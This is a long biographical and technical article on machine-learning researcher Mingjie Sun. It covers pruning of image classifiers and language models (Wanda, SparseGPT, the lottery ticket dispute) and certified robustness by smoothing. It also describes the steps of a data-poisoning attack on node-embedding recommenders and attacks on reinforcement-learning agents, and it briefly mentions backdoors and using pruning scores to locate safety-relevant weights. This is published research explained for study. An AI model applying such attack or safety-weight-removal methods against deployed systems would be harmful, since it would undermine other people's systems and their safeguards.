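# Mingjie Sun: career and research on pruning, robustness and the internals of language models

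## Education, doctoral research and present position

Mingjie Sun (孙明杰) is a machine-learning researcher who mostly studies how much of a trained neural network can be removed without harm, how an adversary can mislead it, and what the numbers inside a language model look like as it processes text. Sun studied at Tsinghua University in Beijing, then earned a PhD in computer science at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh under Zico Kolter. In June 2026, a profile on a site that compiles researchers' details from other sources listed Sun as a member of technical staff at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company. Almost all of Sun's research is collaborative, and Zhuang Liu, now an assistant professor at Princeton, has been a collaborator since 2018.

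Several researchers publish under the name Mingjie Sun. This one is fairly easy to identify across two universities because the code for a 2018 paper written at Tsinghua in Beijing and the web page for a 2023 paper written at Carnegie Mellon in Pittsburgh are both under the account name Eric-mingjie.

### Weights, activations and tokens

A neural network consists of many small units, each of which multiplies its input numbers by weights and adds up the results. A weight is a number learned in training that sets how strongly one unit affects another, and it stays fixed once training ends. An activation is a number that the network computes while processing an input, so activations change with every input.

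Suppose a unit receives 6 and 0.1 from two earlier units, and its weights on them are 0.5 and 4. It computes 6 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 4 = 3.4 (real networks usually pass the sum through a further simple function). The smaller weight contributes 3 of the 3.4 because it multiplies a much larger activation, so choosing which weight to remove by size alone would remove the wrong one. Sun's later work on pruning, which means cutting weights out of a network to make it smaller or faster, is based on the idea that a weight's importance depends on the activation it multiplies as well as on its size.

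Language models read and write in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The model turns each token into a row of numbers and sends the rows through a stack of layers. Each layer passes the next a table of activations, called the hidden state, with one row per token. If each row has 4,096 numbers, a ten-token sentence has 40,960 activations at each layer.

A pretrained model has already been trained on a large amount of general data, and others can use it as it is or adapt it. Few universities could afford to train a large language model, and even retraining one is expensive. In *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (2023), Sun, Liu and colleagues gave the expense of retraining as a reason for designing Wanda, a pruning method that doesn't require it.

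### Tsinghua and Berkeley

Sun was in the Yao Class at Tsinghua, a small and very selective undergraduate programme in computer science. Andrew Yao, a theoretical computer scientist who won the Turing Award in 2000, founded it in 2005. Sun's university e-mail name ended in 15, which is weak evidence of entry in 2015. Liu attended the same programme, then did a PhD at the University of California, Berkeley, with Trevor Darrell, whose group works on computer vision.

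Sun visited Berkeley while still affiliated with Tsinghua, and two papers of 2018 carry a footnote crediting the visit. One came from Darrell's group. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, found that a network pruned in whole blocks often does no better than a network of the same shape trained from scratch. Liu and Sun contributed equally, and the other authors were Darrell, Tinghui Zhou at Berkeley and Gao Huang at Tsinghua. The paper won the best paper award at a NeurIPS 2018 workshop on compact neural networks and then appeared at ICLR 2019, according to the list of Liu's publications at Princeton University. (NeurIPS and ICLR are two of the main conferences in machine learning.)

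Sun was the first author of the other Berkeley paper, which is about computer security. The co-authors included Dawn Song, a security researcher at Berkeley, as well as Bo Li, Chaowei Xiao and Jian Tang. *Data Poisoning Attack against Unsupervised Node Embedding Methods* (Sun, Tang and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack on software that social networks can use to suggest new contacts. A computer stores such a network as a graph, with a node for each person and an edge for each connection. A node-embedding method gives every node a list of numbers, 128 of them in these experiments, so that people with similar connections end up with similar lists. If two unconnected people have similar lists, the site can recommend one to the other. The attacker only adds or removes a few edges, for instance by opening accounts and following people, and leaves the software itself alone. The method then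 learns from the altered graph. Tampering with training data in this way is called data poisoning.

To choose the most damaging edges, the attacker needs to know how the final similarity score responds to each one, which is to say a gradient. Earlier attacks on graphs got their gradients from the labels that a supervised network learns to predict, and node embeddings have no labels. The team went round the problem with a recent mathematical result about two popular methods, DeepWalk and LINE. Both in effect compute a large table Z from the graph's connections and then look for two smaller tables, X and Y, whose product XYᵀ comes close to Z. The embeddings are the rows of X. At the best fit, a small nudge to X no longer reduces the error, and from that condition one can derive how row i of X shifts when a single entry Z_ij changes:

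∂X_i / ∂Z_ij = (Σ Y_k Y_kᵀ)⁻¹ Y_j

where the sum runs over the entries k that are nonzero in row i of Z. The rest is the chain rule, from edges to Z, from Z to X and from X to the score. The algorithm treats every possible edge as a number between 0 and 1, moves those numbers in the direction the attacker wants, and at the end adds the missing edges whose numbers have come closest to 1. There is a shortcut in the derivation: it holds each node's number of connections fixed, although adding an edge changes it.

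Sun and colleagues tested this on a Facebook graph of 4,039 people and two scientific citation networks, with 32 target pairs for each kind of attack. When the goal was to make two nodes look more alike, the method beat random additions by a wide margin. So did a much simpler method, which ranks nodes by a version of PageRank, Google's old measure of importance, and connects the targets to the top-ranked nodes. This is because the optimised attack mostly joined each target to the other target's neighbours, a strategy that is easy to find without optimisation. In the indirect attacks, the attacker could not change any edge of the two targets, but a few edges between one target's neighbours and the other's still moved the score. Results were less consistent when the goal was to make two nodes look less alike. On one of the citation networks, the method did about as well against DeepWalk as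 random additions, which could already cut the similarity score by as much as 0.8.

Xiao, Li and Song also co-wrote a July 2019 paper on reinforcement learning, in which an agent such as a game player or a robot controller learns from rewards. Most earlier attacks on such agents had altered what the agent sees. *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Pan et al., 2019) classifies attacks by whether they change the agent's observations, its actions or the physics of its surroundings, and adds ten new attacks to fill gaps in that classification. An attacker could, for example, change the surface of a road or the distribution of a robot's mass so that a policy learned under the old conditions fails. Of the twelve attacks in their catalogue, the team rated only this kind as physically feasible.

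They also tried to make the attack faster. An attacker who cannot see inside an agent can estimate a gradient by raising and then lowering each pixel's value and recording how the output changes. This takes two queries per pixel, or 14,112 for a grey picture of 84 by 84 pixels, and a game shows a new picture many times a second. Sensitive pixels tend to lie close together, so the team's sampler tried some pixels at random and then searched around the ones that affected the output most. They rated this as still too slow for real-time use. The attack became fast enough once they computed a disturbance from a few frames and reused it on the frames that followed.

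Sun was one of nine authors on that paper, and Xiao and Xinlei Pan shared first authorship, so it is better evidence of what Sun was working on than of what Sun contributed. The graph paper is clearer evidence of Sun's own contribution. Both papers study how a trained system behaves when someone attacks it, and Sun continued to work on that question during the doctorate.

### Carnegie Mellon

Sun still listed Tsinghua as an affiliation in July 2019, and then did a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, advised by J. Zico Kolter. According to ExpertFile's *Zico Kolter*, Kolter received a PhD in computer science from Stanford in 2010, was a postdoctoral researcher at MIT for two years, and is now a professor of computer science and head of Carnegie Mellon's Machine Learning Department. Much of Kolter's research is on robustness, which is whether a model keeps giving the right answer when its input changes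 slightly or comes from a new source.

The available profile of Sun lists computer science, although Kolter's post might suggest machine learning, which is a separate department in the same school. According to an older biography, Thrival Festival's *Zico Kolter*, Kolter held an appointment in the Computer Science Department and only an affiliated one in Machine Learning, so it is not surprising that a student of Kolter's would take the degree in computer science.

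Sun first worked with Kolter on robustness, including certified guarantees and hidden backdoors in classifiers. Sun later turned to language models and collaborated again with Liu, who had moved from Berkeley to Meta by 2023. The two were equal first authors on the Wanda paper, which they wrote with Kolter and Anna Bair, who was also at Carnegie Mellon.

Liu was a senior research scientist at FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory, before going to Princeton. Liu's early paper on DenseNet, an image-recognition network, won the best paper award in 2017 at CVPR, the main computer-vision conference. In a short biography, Liu mentions a preference for simple models, methods and hypotheses, and lists both pruning papers with Sun among the examples. The core of Wanda is simple enough to fit in a few lines of code.

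Sun then wrote two more papers with Kolter and Liu. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024), also co-written with Xinlei Chen, describes a few extremely large activations inside language models. It appeared at COLM, a conference on language modelling. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) examines how recognisable each model's writing is, and appeared at ICML, a major machine-learning conference. Sun and Yida Yin were its equal first authors, with Zhiqiu Xu, Kolter and Liu as co-authors.

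Part of the funding came from industry. The Wanda paper acknowledges support for Sun and Bair from the Bosch Center for Artificial Intelligence, a research unit of the German engineering company Bosch. Kolter was once the centre's chief scientist of AI research, according to an undated Thrival Festival biography, and this probably explains the connection. The acknowledgement does not give the terms of the support or tie it to any particular result.

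The year Sun finished the doctorate is uncertain. Sun and Kolter published joint papers as late as 2025, and a June 2026 profile places Sun in industry, so Sun most likely moved in 2025 or the first half of 2026. An earlier move is possible, because a paper can appear long after its author has left.

### Thinking Machines Lab

The only source for Sun's present job is that profile, which is second-hand and describes June 2026, not the end of the year. AI companies use "member of technical staff" for researchers and engineers of very different seniority, so the title gives little idea of what Sun does there.

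Mira Murati, former chief technology officer of OpenAI, announced Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025. Her five co-founders had all worked at OpenAI. They included John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Lilian Weng, a former vice president there for safety research. Contrary Research's *Thinking Machines Lab*, a profile from an investment firm, puts the early research staff at roughly 30, of whom 20 came from OpenAI.

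Thinking Machines Lab describes itself as a research and product company that aims to make AI systems easier to understand and to adapt to a user's needs. It is building models that handle several kinds of input, such as text and images, and it emphasizes systems that work with people over fully autonomous ones. It objects that only a few laboratories know how the most advanced systems are trained, and it promises to publish papers, technical posts and code often. Sun has not publicly explained the move, though this promise may have appealed to a researcher whose academic work came with public code.

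The company has committed to preventing misuse of the models it releases, sharing its methods for building safe systems with the rest of the industry, and helping outside researchers work on alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend) by giving them code, data and model specifications. It expects current methods, such as having testers attack a model before release and monitoring it afterwards, to provide lessons for more capable systems. These are the company's positions, and Sun appears to have published no talk, interview or essay on AI risk or governance.

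## Pruning: which weights a network can lose

Pruning comes in two main forms. Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero anywhere in the network and leaves the network's shape unchanged. Structured pruning removes whole units or layers, leaving an ordinary, smaller network. A network's sparsity is the share of its weights that are zero. At the same sparsity, unstructured pruning usually does less damage, but it rarely makes a network faster because most computers multiply by scattered zeros as slowly as by any other number.

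Sun's two main pruning papers, on image classifiers (2018) and language models (2023), treat the surviving weights very differently.

### Inherited weights or inherited shape

Researchers usually train a large network, prune it, and then fine-tune what is left, which means training it a little longer to regain lost accuracy. Most assumed that the surviving weights were valuable, and much of the field worked on better ways to choose them. Liu and colleagues tested this assumption by keeping only the shape of the pruned network, filling it with random weights and training it from the start.

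A small network needs less computing for each epoch (one pass through the training data), so it gets less computing overall if it trains for the same number of epochs as the large one. The team therefore trained each shape in two ways. "Scratch-E" uses the same number of epochs as the large network. "Scratch-B" trains for longer to match the large network's computing budget, although on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the team never more than doubled the epochs.

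The networks were convolutional, meaning they apply small grids of weights, called filters, at every position in an image. Each filter produces one channel of output. L1-norm pruning removes the filters in each layer whose weights have the smallest total absolute value, and a person sets the proportion to remove from each layer. Network Slimming gives every channel a scaling factor, pushes these factors towards zero during training, and then removes the channels with the smallest factors. It compares channels across the whole network, so the algorithm determines each layer's width. The table shows percentage accuracy on ImageNet for these two structured methods and for unstructured pruning by weight size.

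| Method and network | Unpruned | Fine-tuned | Scratch-E | Scratch-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1-norm, ResNet-34 (lighter pruning) | 73.31 | 72.56 | 72.77 | 73.03 |
| Network Slimming, VGG-11, 50% of channels removed | 70.84 | 68.62 | 70.00 | 71.18 |
| Unstructured, ResNet-50, 60% of weights removed | 76.15 | 76.09 | 73.69 | 74.91 |

In both structured cases, training from random weights worked better than fine-tuning inherited ones. The same was true of ThiNet, a third structured method, which removes the channels that least affect the next layer. One ResNet-50 pruned this way lost 6.72 points of accuracy with fine-tuning and 4.56 with Scratch-B. Liu and colleagues concluded that structured pruning's contribution is the architecture, meaning the number and width of the layers. Someone who has chosen that architecture in advance doesn't need to train the large network.

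On VGG networks, the architectures that Network Slimming found needed only a fifth of the parameters of uniformly pruned networks to reach the same accuracy. But on the more modern ResNets and DenseNets, they were often no better than uniformly pruned ones.

The conclusion does not hold for unstructured pruning on ImageNet, as the last row of the table shows. On CIFAR, a set of much smaller images, starting from random weights mostly worked as well until the team removed 95% of the weights, at which point it sometimes did worse. The team suggested that very sparse networks are hard to train directly, or that the size and complexity of ImageNet explain the result, but did not determine which.

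Later critics objected that the fine-tuning had been too weak. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned for 20 epochs on ImageNet, at the lowest learning rate used for the large network (the learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights). *Dynamical Isometry* (2021) reports that a filter-pruned ResNet-34 outperformed the best version trained from scratch when it was fine-tuned for 90 epochs with a gradually falling rate. *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning* (2023) also found in its tests that fine-tuning was generally better than training from scratch, by a wide margin on ImageNet.

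The objection is fair, but those 90 epochs come on top of the large network's training, whereas Scratch-B gets at most as much computing as that training alone. The later result shows that pruning is worthwhile for someone who already has a large trained network, as Liu and colleagues had accepted, but not that anyone should train a large network in order to prune it.

### The lottery ticket dispute

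Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, also trained sparse networks from the start, but they found that the starting weights were essential. They train a network, remove the smallest weights and reset the rest to their initial random values. They repeat this many times, removing a few more weights each time. The hypothesis is that a large random network contains a much smaller one, a "winning ticket", that can match the large network's accuracy in no more training steps if it starts from its initial values.

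The control network had the same connections as the ticket but new random values for them. In a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, with 21% of the weights left, the ticket reached its lowest error on held-out data 2.51 times as fast as the control and was half a percentage point more accurate.

Liu and colleagues traced the disagreement to the learning rate. They pruned a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 by 80% and trained it from both kinds of starting weights. At the common rate of 0.1, the winning ticket scored 91.83% and new random weights 91.69%, a difference within the noise. At 0.01, the ticket led 90.92% to 89.71%, but both did worse than at the higher rate. The team attributes the ticket's lead at 0.01 to the smaller steps, which leave the final weights close to where they began, so the starting values matter more. For structured pruning, the ticket had no advantage at either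 rate.

Frankle and Carbin replied in the published version of their paper, confirming that a VGG-19 network with up to 80% of its weights removed trains just as well from new random values. Past that point, they found winning tickets with up to 98.5% of the weights removed, while the same connections did much worse with new values. They hypothesised that a large network has enough spare capacity to succeed from any reasonable start, and that a very sparse one needs a lucky start. To find these tickets at a learning rate of 0.1, they had to raise the rate gradually from zero over the first 10,000 steps. Without this warm-up they, like Liu and colleagues, found none.

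The boundary between the two regimes is not sharp. In Liu and colleagues' results, a VGG-19 with 95% of its convolutional weights removed reached 93.63% accuracy when trained from random initial weights, against 93.50% for the unpruned network. Part of the difference from Frankle and Carbin's results may be that warm-up raised the accuracy of their unpruned network by about a point, so their sparse networks needed a higher accuracy to match it.

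The original hypothesis did not fully hold on larger networks. In *Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues found that tickets for ResNet-50 on ImageNet were no better than random subnetworks when their weights were reset to their values from before training. Resetting them to their values from the sixth of 90 epochs instead let the team remove 80% of the network's weights without losing accuracy.

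A later version of that work, *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019), offers an explanation. The team trained two copies of a network from the same point, with the data in different random orders, and measured the error along a straight line between their final weights. They called the network stable if the error didn't rise along that line. Very sparse subnetworks reached full accuracy only when they were stable, and in large networks stability appeared some way into training.

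Maene, Li and Moens (2021), in *Towards Understanding Iterative Magnitude Pruning*, concluded that finding the existing tickets by this method required training the full network first. The choice of connections in a ticket therefore already contains information from that training. So using a winning ticket does not let one skip training the large network, which Liu and colleagues had pointed out is possible with structured pruning.

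### How Wanda chooses weights

All of these methods require training. Magnitude pruning without retraining takes little compute because it only removes the smallest weights, but it works badly on large language models. Frantar and Alistarh (2023) found in *SparseGPT* that when magnitude pruning was applied to OPT-175B, a model with 175 billion parameters, accuracy held only up to 10% sparsity and collapsed beyond 30%.

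Sun and colleagues blamed the fact that magnitude pruning ignores activations, since a few features in a large language model are about 100 times larger than the rest. Wanda therefore scores each weight by

S_ij = |W_ij| · ‖X_j‖₂

where W_ij is the weight from input j to output i. The second factor, the norm, is the square root of the sum of the squares of input j over all the tokens in a sample of text. This sample is the calibration data, and in the main experiments it consisted of 128 passages from C4, a collection of web text.

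Suppose one output has four weights, 2.0, −0.5, 1.0 and 0.1, and their inputs have norms of 1, 10, 1 and 8. Wanda's scores are then 2.0, 5.0, 1.0 and 0.8. At 50% sparsity, magnitude pruning keeps 2.0 and 1.0, while Wanda keeps 2.0 and −0.5. If the inputs are uncorrelated, the squared error in the output is the sum of the squared scores of the removed weights. This error is 5.0² + 0.8² = 25.64 for magnitude pruning and 1.0² + 0.8² = 1.64 for Wanda.

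Wanda compares weights only within a row, so every output loses the same share of its weights. It prunes the layers in order from first to last, and computes the norms of each layer's inputs after pruning the layers before it. The remaining weights keep their values, and the model can be used without retraining.

Row-by-row comparison helped, even though it prevents the method from taking more weights from unimportant outputs. Sun and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts text. If the model gives the correct next token a probability p_t at each of N positions, perplexity is exp(−(1/N) Σ log p_t). A model with a perplexity of 6 is roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among six tokens. On LLaMA-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model from Meta, Wanda's score gave a perplexity of 7.95 when it compared weights across a whole layer and 7.26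 when it compared them within rows. Row-by-row comparison did not help in image classifiers, so the benefit may be peculiar to language models.

### SparseGPT and the measured results

SparseGPT, which Frantar and Alistarh published five months before Wanda, also avoids retraining, but it changes the weights that remain. It treats each layer as a regression problem: find a sparse set of weights whose outputs on the calibration data are as close as possible to the original outputs. The calculation uses the matrix H = XXᵀ, which records how strongly the inputs vary together. Removing weight w_m adds an error of w_m² / [H⁻¹]_mm, and the best correction to the other weights is

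δ = −(w_m / [H⁻¹]_mm) · H⁻¹_:,m

where H⁻¹_:,m is column m of the inverse of H. In the row above, suppose that the first and third inputs were always identical. One could then delete the weight of 1.0 and raise the 2.0 to 3.0 without changing the output at all. SparseGPT can make such a correction, while Wanda would simply lose the third input's contribution.

Wanda's score is a simplified form of SparseGPT's. If the correlations between inputs are ignored, only the diagonal entries of H remain, ‖X_j‖², and the error from removing a weight becomes (|W_ij| · ‖X_j‖₂)². This is the square of Wanda's score, so it ranks the weights in the same order. The simplification goes back to Optimal Brain Damage, a pruning method that Yann LeCun and colleagues published in 1989. It also avoids inverting a large matrix. The amount of computation grows with the cube of a layer's width in SparseGPT, but with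 the square in Wanda.

The table compares the methods on LLaMA-7B. Accuracy is the average over seven tasks. The times exclude running the calibration text through the model, which both methods require.

| LLaMA-7B | Perplexity, 50% sparsity | Accuracy, 50% sparsity | Perplexity, 2:4 pattern | Time to score weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 5.68 | 59.99% | 5.68 | – |
| Magnitude | 17.29 | 46.94% | 42.13 | – |
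| SparseGPT | 7.22 | 54.94% | 11.00 | 203.1 s |
| Wanda | 7.26 | 54.21% | 11.53 | 0.54 s |

Wanda did almost as well as SparseGPT in a tiny fraction of the time. It also needed less calibration data. With a single passage, its perplexity stayed below 7.7, while SparseGPT's rose above 10. Removing half the weights of a model this small still lowered its accuracy by more than five points with either method. Larger models lose less accuracy. LLaMA-65B scored 66.97% before pruning and 66.67% after Wanda removed half its weights, still above the unpruned 30-billion-parameter model's 65.38%.

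The 2:4 pattern is a compromise between structured and unstructured pruning. In every group of four consecutive weights, at most two may be nonzero, which lets some Nvidia chips skip computations. Sun and colleagues measured a speed-up of about 1.6 times for the matrix multiplications in LLaMA-65B. The time to run the whole of LLaMA-7B fell from 312 to 251 milliseconds, a speed-up of 1.24 times. Any method that produces the 2:4 pattern gives the same speed-up.

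The 2:4 pattern also does much more damage than unstructured pruning, and a smaller unpruned model was generally more accurate than a larger one pruned this way. Wanda doesn't require retraining, but retraining repairs much of the loss from the 2:4 pattern, the setting where Wanda makes a model faster. Up to three days of retraining on four graphics processors lowered the perplexity of the 2:4 version of LLaMA-7B from 11.53 to 7.02.

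### Where Wanda weakens, and its later rivals

Wanda's clearest weakness is high sparsity. Its perplexity on LLaMA-7B was close to SparseGPT's at 60% sparsity (10.66 against 10.51), but at 80% it was about 5,000, against about 200 for SparseGPT. Both models are unusable at 80%, and Sun and colleagues suggested using a small unpruned model instead. Wanda does not correct the weights that survive pruning. Adding that step made little difference at 50% sparsity but cut perplexity from 84.50 to 29.65 at 70%.

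Wanda's other weakness is small models. With half the weights removed, the 1.3-billion-parameter version of OPT had a perplexity of 19.12 under Wanda and 17.44 under SparseGPT, while the 13-billion version had nearly the same perplexity under both. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows a similar pattern on mathematics tests. Its experiments used Wanda to delete half the weights in only the gate projection matrices of Qwen models of three sizes. The seven-billion-parameter model's score fell from 40.2% to 39.4%, the three-billion model's from 37.7% to 21.1%, and the half-billion model's from 10.4% to 1.9%.

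Perplexity can also fail to reflect damage from pruning. Sun and colleagues found that Wanda and SparseGPT gave LLaMA-2-70B the same perplexity at 60% sparsity. *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning* (2026) tested both methods at that sparsity on a newer 70-billion-parameter model. With calibration text that was heavy in mathematics, SparseGPT retained 71.4% of the model's capability on average and Wanda 64.6%. The models differ, so the results do not directly contradict each other, but they are a reason to distrust a tie in perplexity alone.

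Several newer methods keep Wanda's score and add information to it:

- Wanda++ (2025) uses gradients computed within each block of the model. According to *LLMs can Compress LLMs* (2026), it improves on Wanda's perplexity by up to 32% and prunes a seven-billion-parameter model in under ten minutes.
- *F-WANDA* (2026) describes a version that uses one extra backward pass to estimate which units matter most. At 50% sparsity, it gained 1.6 points over Wanda on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, for about 2.4 times the pruning time. With the 2:4 pattern, it is identical to Wanda.
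- *QK-Wanda* (2026) scores two linked sets of weights, the queries and keys, together. At 80% sparsity, it beat Wanda on some models and did far worse on another.

Wanda is thus no longer the most accurate method of its kind, though the gains at 50% sparsity are modest and take extra time. Perplexities from different papers are hard to compare. F-WANDA's perplexity for LLaMA-2-7B is 6.85, worse than the 6.42 Sun and colleagues reported for plain Wanda on the same model, so the two teams must have measured perplexity differently. Other researchers have used Wanda's score to study which weights encode a model's safety training.

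### Pruning against training from scratch, in language models

Sun and Liu returned to their 2018 question as co-authors of *Small LLMs* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), this time with language models. The team trained a model with the architecture of Llama-3.1-8B on 200 billion tokens, removed about half its weights by several methods, and retrained each pruned model on another 50 billion. They then trained models of the same pruned shapes from random weights, once on the 50 billion tokens and once on all 250 billion.

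Models that started from inherited weights always outperformed those that started from random weights when both were trained on 50 billion tokens. With unstructured Wanda, the pruned model averaged 68.1% on eight tests, and the one trained from random weights averaged 61.6%. The advantage shrank as the team removed more of the model, and it had almost disappeared when they removed about 81%.

With all 250 billion tokens, training from scratch came much closer, reaching 67.2% for the Wanda shape, slightly behind the pruned model. For a method that removes whole layers, it beat the pruned model by 66.2% to 64.4%. The team concluded that pruning keeps its advantage when it selects individual weights, but that longer training can make up for it when pruning removes larger pieces. Liu and colleagues had found something similar in image classifiers. Some individual results don't fit this conclusion,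 however. Two structured methods, FLAP and Sheared LLaMA, stayed ahead of the longer training by 1.4 and 0.6 points, while SparseGPT with the 2:4 pattern fell 0.4 points behind.

The 50-billion-token comparison is the relevant one for most users, because companies such as Meta have already paid to train the large model and released it for free. Unstructured Wanda produced the most accurate model in the study, but on the team's hardware it ran no faster than the unpruned original.

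## Robustness: guarantees, backdoors and changing data

Between the pruning papers of 2018 and 2023, Sun worked mostly on image classifiers that face unfamiliar inputs, either because an attacker has interfered or because the data have changed. Much of this work concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier gets them wrong.

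Researchers often measure the alteration by its L2 norm, which Wanda's score also uses. Here it is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the colour values, each measured on a scale from 0 to 1. An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so an alteration with a norm of 0.5, spread evenly, changes each by about a third of one step on the usual 255-step scale. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) note in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* that modern classifiers often have close to 0% accuracy against an attacker limited to that norm.

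Many early defences worked against the attacks known at the time but later failed against stronger ones. Certified robustness is meant to prevent this by guaranteeing that changing an input by less than a stated amount will not alter the classifier's answer, whichever attack produced the change.

### Voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing can give such a guarantee for any classifier. It adds random noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy and returns the majority answer. If f is the original classifier, the smoothed classifier g is

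g(x) = the class c with the highest probability P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

The noise ε is Gaussian (it follows a bell curve), and σ sets its strength. At σ = 0.5, a typical colour value moves by half its range, so the noise is far larger than the alterations it protects against and in effect masks them.

Other researchers had already proved guarantees for this method, but they were weaker than they needed to be. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the majority answer stays the same for every alteration with an L2 norm below

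R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here p_A is the probability that f gives a noisy copy the most common answer, and p_B is the probability of the runner-up. The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the certified radius R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. If p_A were 0.99 and p_B were 0.01, R would rise to about 1.16.

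The proof is easiest to follow with two classes. When an attacker shifts the image by δ, the whole cloud of noisy copies shifts with it, and most of the new cloud overlaps the old one. Cohen and colleagues showed that, of all the classifiers that give the right answer with probability p_A on the old cloud, the one that does worst on the new cloud divides the space with a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. Its probability of giving the right answer on the new cloud is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), where Φ turns a position on the bell curve into a probability. In the example above, a shift of 0.5 lowers this probability from 90% to about 61%, and a shift of 0.64 lowers it to 50%, where the majority could change.

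Since such a worst-case classifier exists, nobody can prove a larger radius from p_A and p_B alone. The proof assumes nothing about f, so f can be a neural network of any size. At the time, smoothing was the only certified defence that worked on full-size ImageNet pictures.

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates a lower limit from a sample of noisy copies, and the size of that sample caps the radius. With 10,000 copies and 99.9% confidence, even a unanimous vote only shows that p_A is at least about 0.9993, which gives a radius of about 3.2σ. A larger radius needs many more copies or stronger noise, which makes the images harder to classify.

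Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifier reached a certified accuracy of 49% on ImageNet at radius 0.5, meaning that it classified 49% of test images correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.5. Without any attack, it classified 67% of images correctly.

### Putting a denoiser in front

Cohen and colleagues had to train their network on noisy images to get these results. An ordinary pretrained classifier was trained on almost none, so it misclassifies most noisy copies, which makes p_A low and the radius small or zero. When Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) smoothed a standard ResNet-50 in *Denoised Smoothing*, its accuracy on ImageNet fell to 12% even with no attacker, and its certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 4%.

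To fix this, they trained a second network, the denoiser D, to clean up each noisy copy before classification, and applied smoothing to the combination f(D(x + ε)). The guarantee still holds because Cohen's theorem applies to any classifier, including one made of two networks. The pretrained classifier doesn't change, much as Wanda later pruned models without changing their remaining weights.

A denoiser normally learns to reproduce the clean image as closely as possible. The team found that certified accuracy rose when they fine-tuned the denoiser to make the classifier give the denoised image the same label as the original, even though the resulting images contained strange artefacts and looked worse to a person.

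This fine-tuning needs gradients from the classifier, and customers of an online image-recognition service cannot access those gradients. The team therefore also fine-tuned denoisers on other, publicly available classifiers. On ImageNet at radius 0.5, certified accuracy was 33% with access to the ResNet-50 and 31% without it, compared with 52% for a network trained on noisy images.

The team also put their denoisers in front of commercial services from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai, and obtained certificates for all four. The demonstration was small, using 100 images and, to save money, only 100 noisy copies of each. With σ set to 0.25 and 99.9% confidence, even a unanimous vote across 100 copies certifies a radius of less than 0.4.

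### Borrowing a diffusion model

Denoised Smoothing still required training a separate denoiser for each noise level. Carlini and colleagues used an existing diffusion model instead. Diffusion models generate images by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step, which they learn to do by restoring images at many noise levels. Carlini and Tramèr were joint first authors, and Sun was one of the four other authors.

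The method, in the team's own description, needed no new technical ideas. During training, a diffusion model sees images of the form √α·x + √(1 − α)·noise, where α falls as the noise grows. Smoothing uses x + σ·noise. Multiplying the second form by √α makes the two match when

σ² = (1 − α)/α

so for a chosen σ one looks up the step with the right α, scales the noisy image, runs the denoiser once and passes the result to an ordinary classifier.

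The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet, in per cent, as reported by Carlini and colleagues and Salman and colleagues. The third row gives the best earlier result at each radius, regardless of method.

| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on noise (2019) | 49 | 37 | 19 | 12 |
| Custom denoiser, ResNet-50 (2020) | 33 | 14 | – | – |
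| Best earlier result | 57.0 | 44.6 | 30.4 | 23.4 |
| Diffusion model, BEiT classifier (2022) | 71.1 | 54.3 | 29.5 | 13.1 |

At radius 0.5, the new method scored 14 points higher than the best earlier result of any kind and 38 points higher than Denoised Smoothing. The 30-point gain in the paper's abstract is over a 2021 attempt by Kyungmin Lee, which applied a similar idea with weaker diffusion models and reached 41%. The advantage disappears at larger radii. The team's explanation is that a diffusion model given a very noisy picture tends to generate new content, sometimes from the wrong class.

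Part of the gain came from a better classifier. BEiT has 305 million parameters and an ordinary accuracy of 88.6% on ImageNet, well above a ResNet-50's. The team separated the classifier's effect from the diffusion model's only on the small images of CIFAR-10. A classifier trained on CIFAR-10 alone reached 55.7% certified accuracy at radius 0.5, and a larger one pretrained on more data reached 63.0%, compared with 41% for Denoised Smoothing. So the diffusion model probably accounts for much of the improvement.

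The diffusion model's advantage as a denoiser seems to come from training on many noise levels. The team trained several diffusion models on CIFAR-10, used each to denoise images at σ = 0.5, and tested an ordinary classifier on the results. The classifier's accuracy was 60.1% when the diffusion model had trained only on that noise level, 68.1% with three levels and 72.3% with the full range.

Running the denoiser once also worked better than the usual step-by-step process, which adds fresh noise at each step and produces sharper but less faithful pictures. A newer procedure that adds no fresh noise worked even better, though it runs the diffusion model 35 times per copy.

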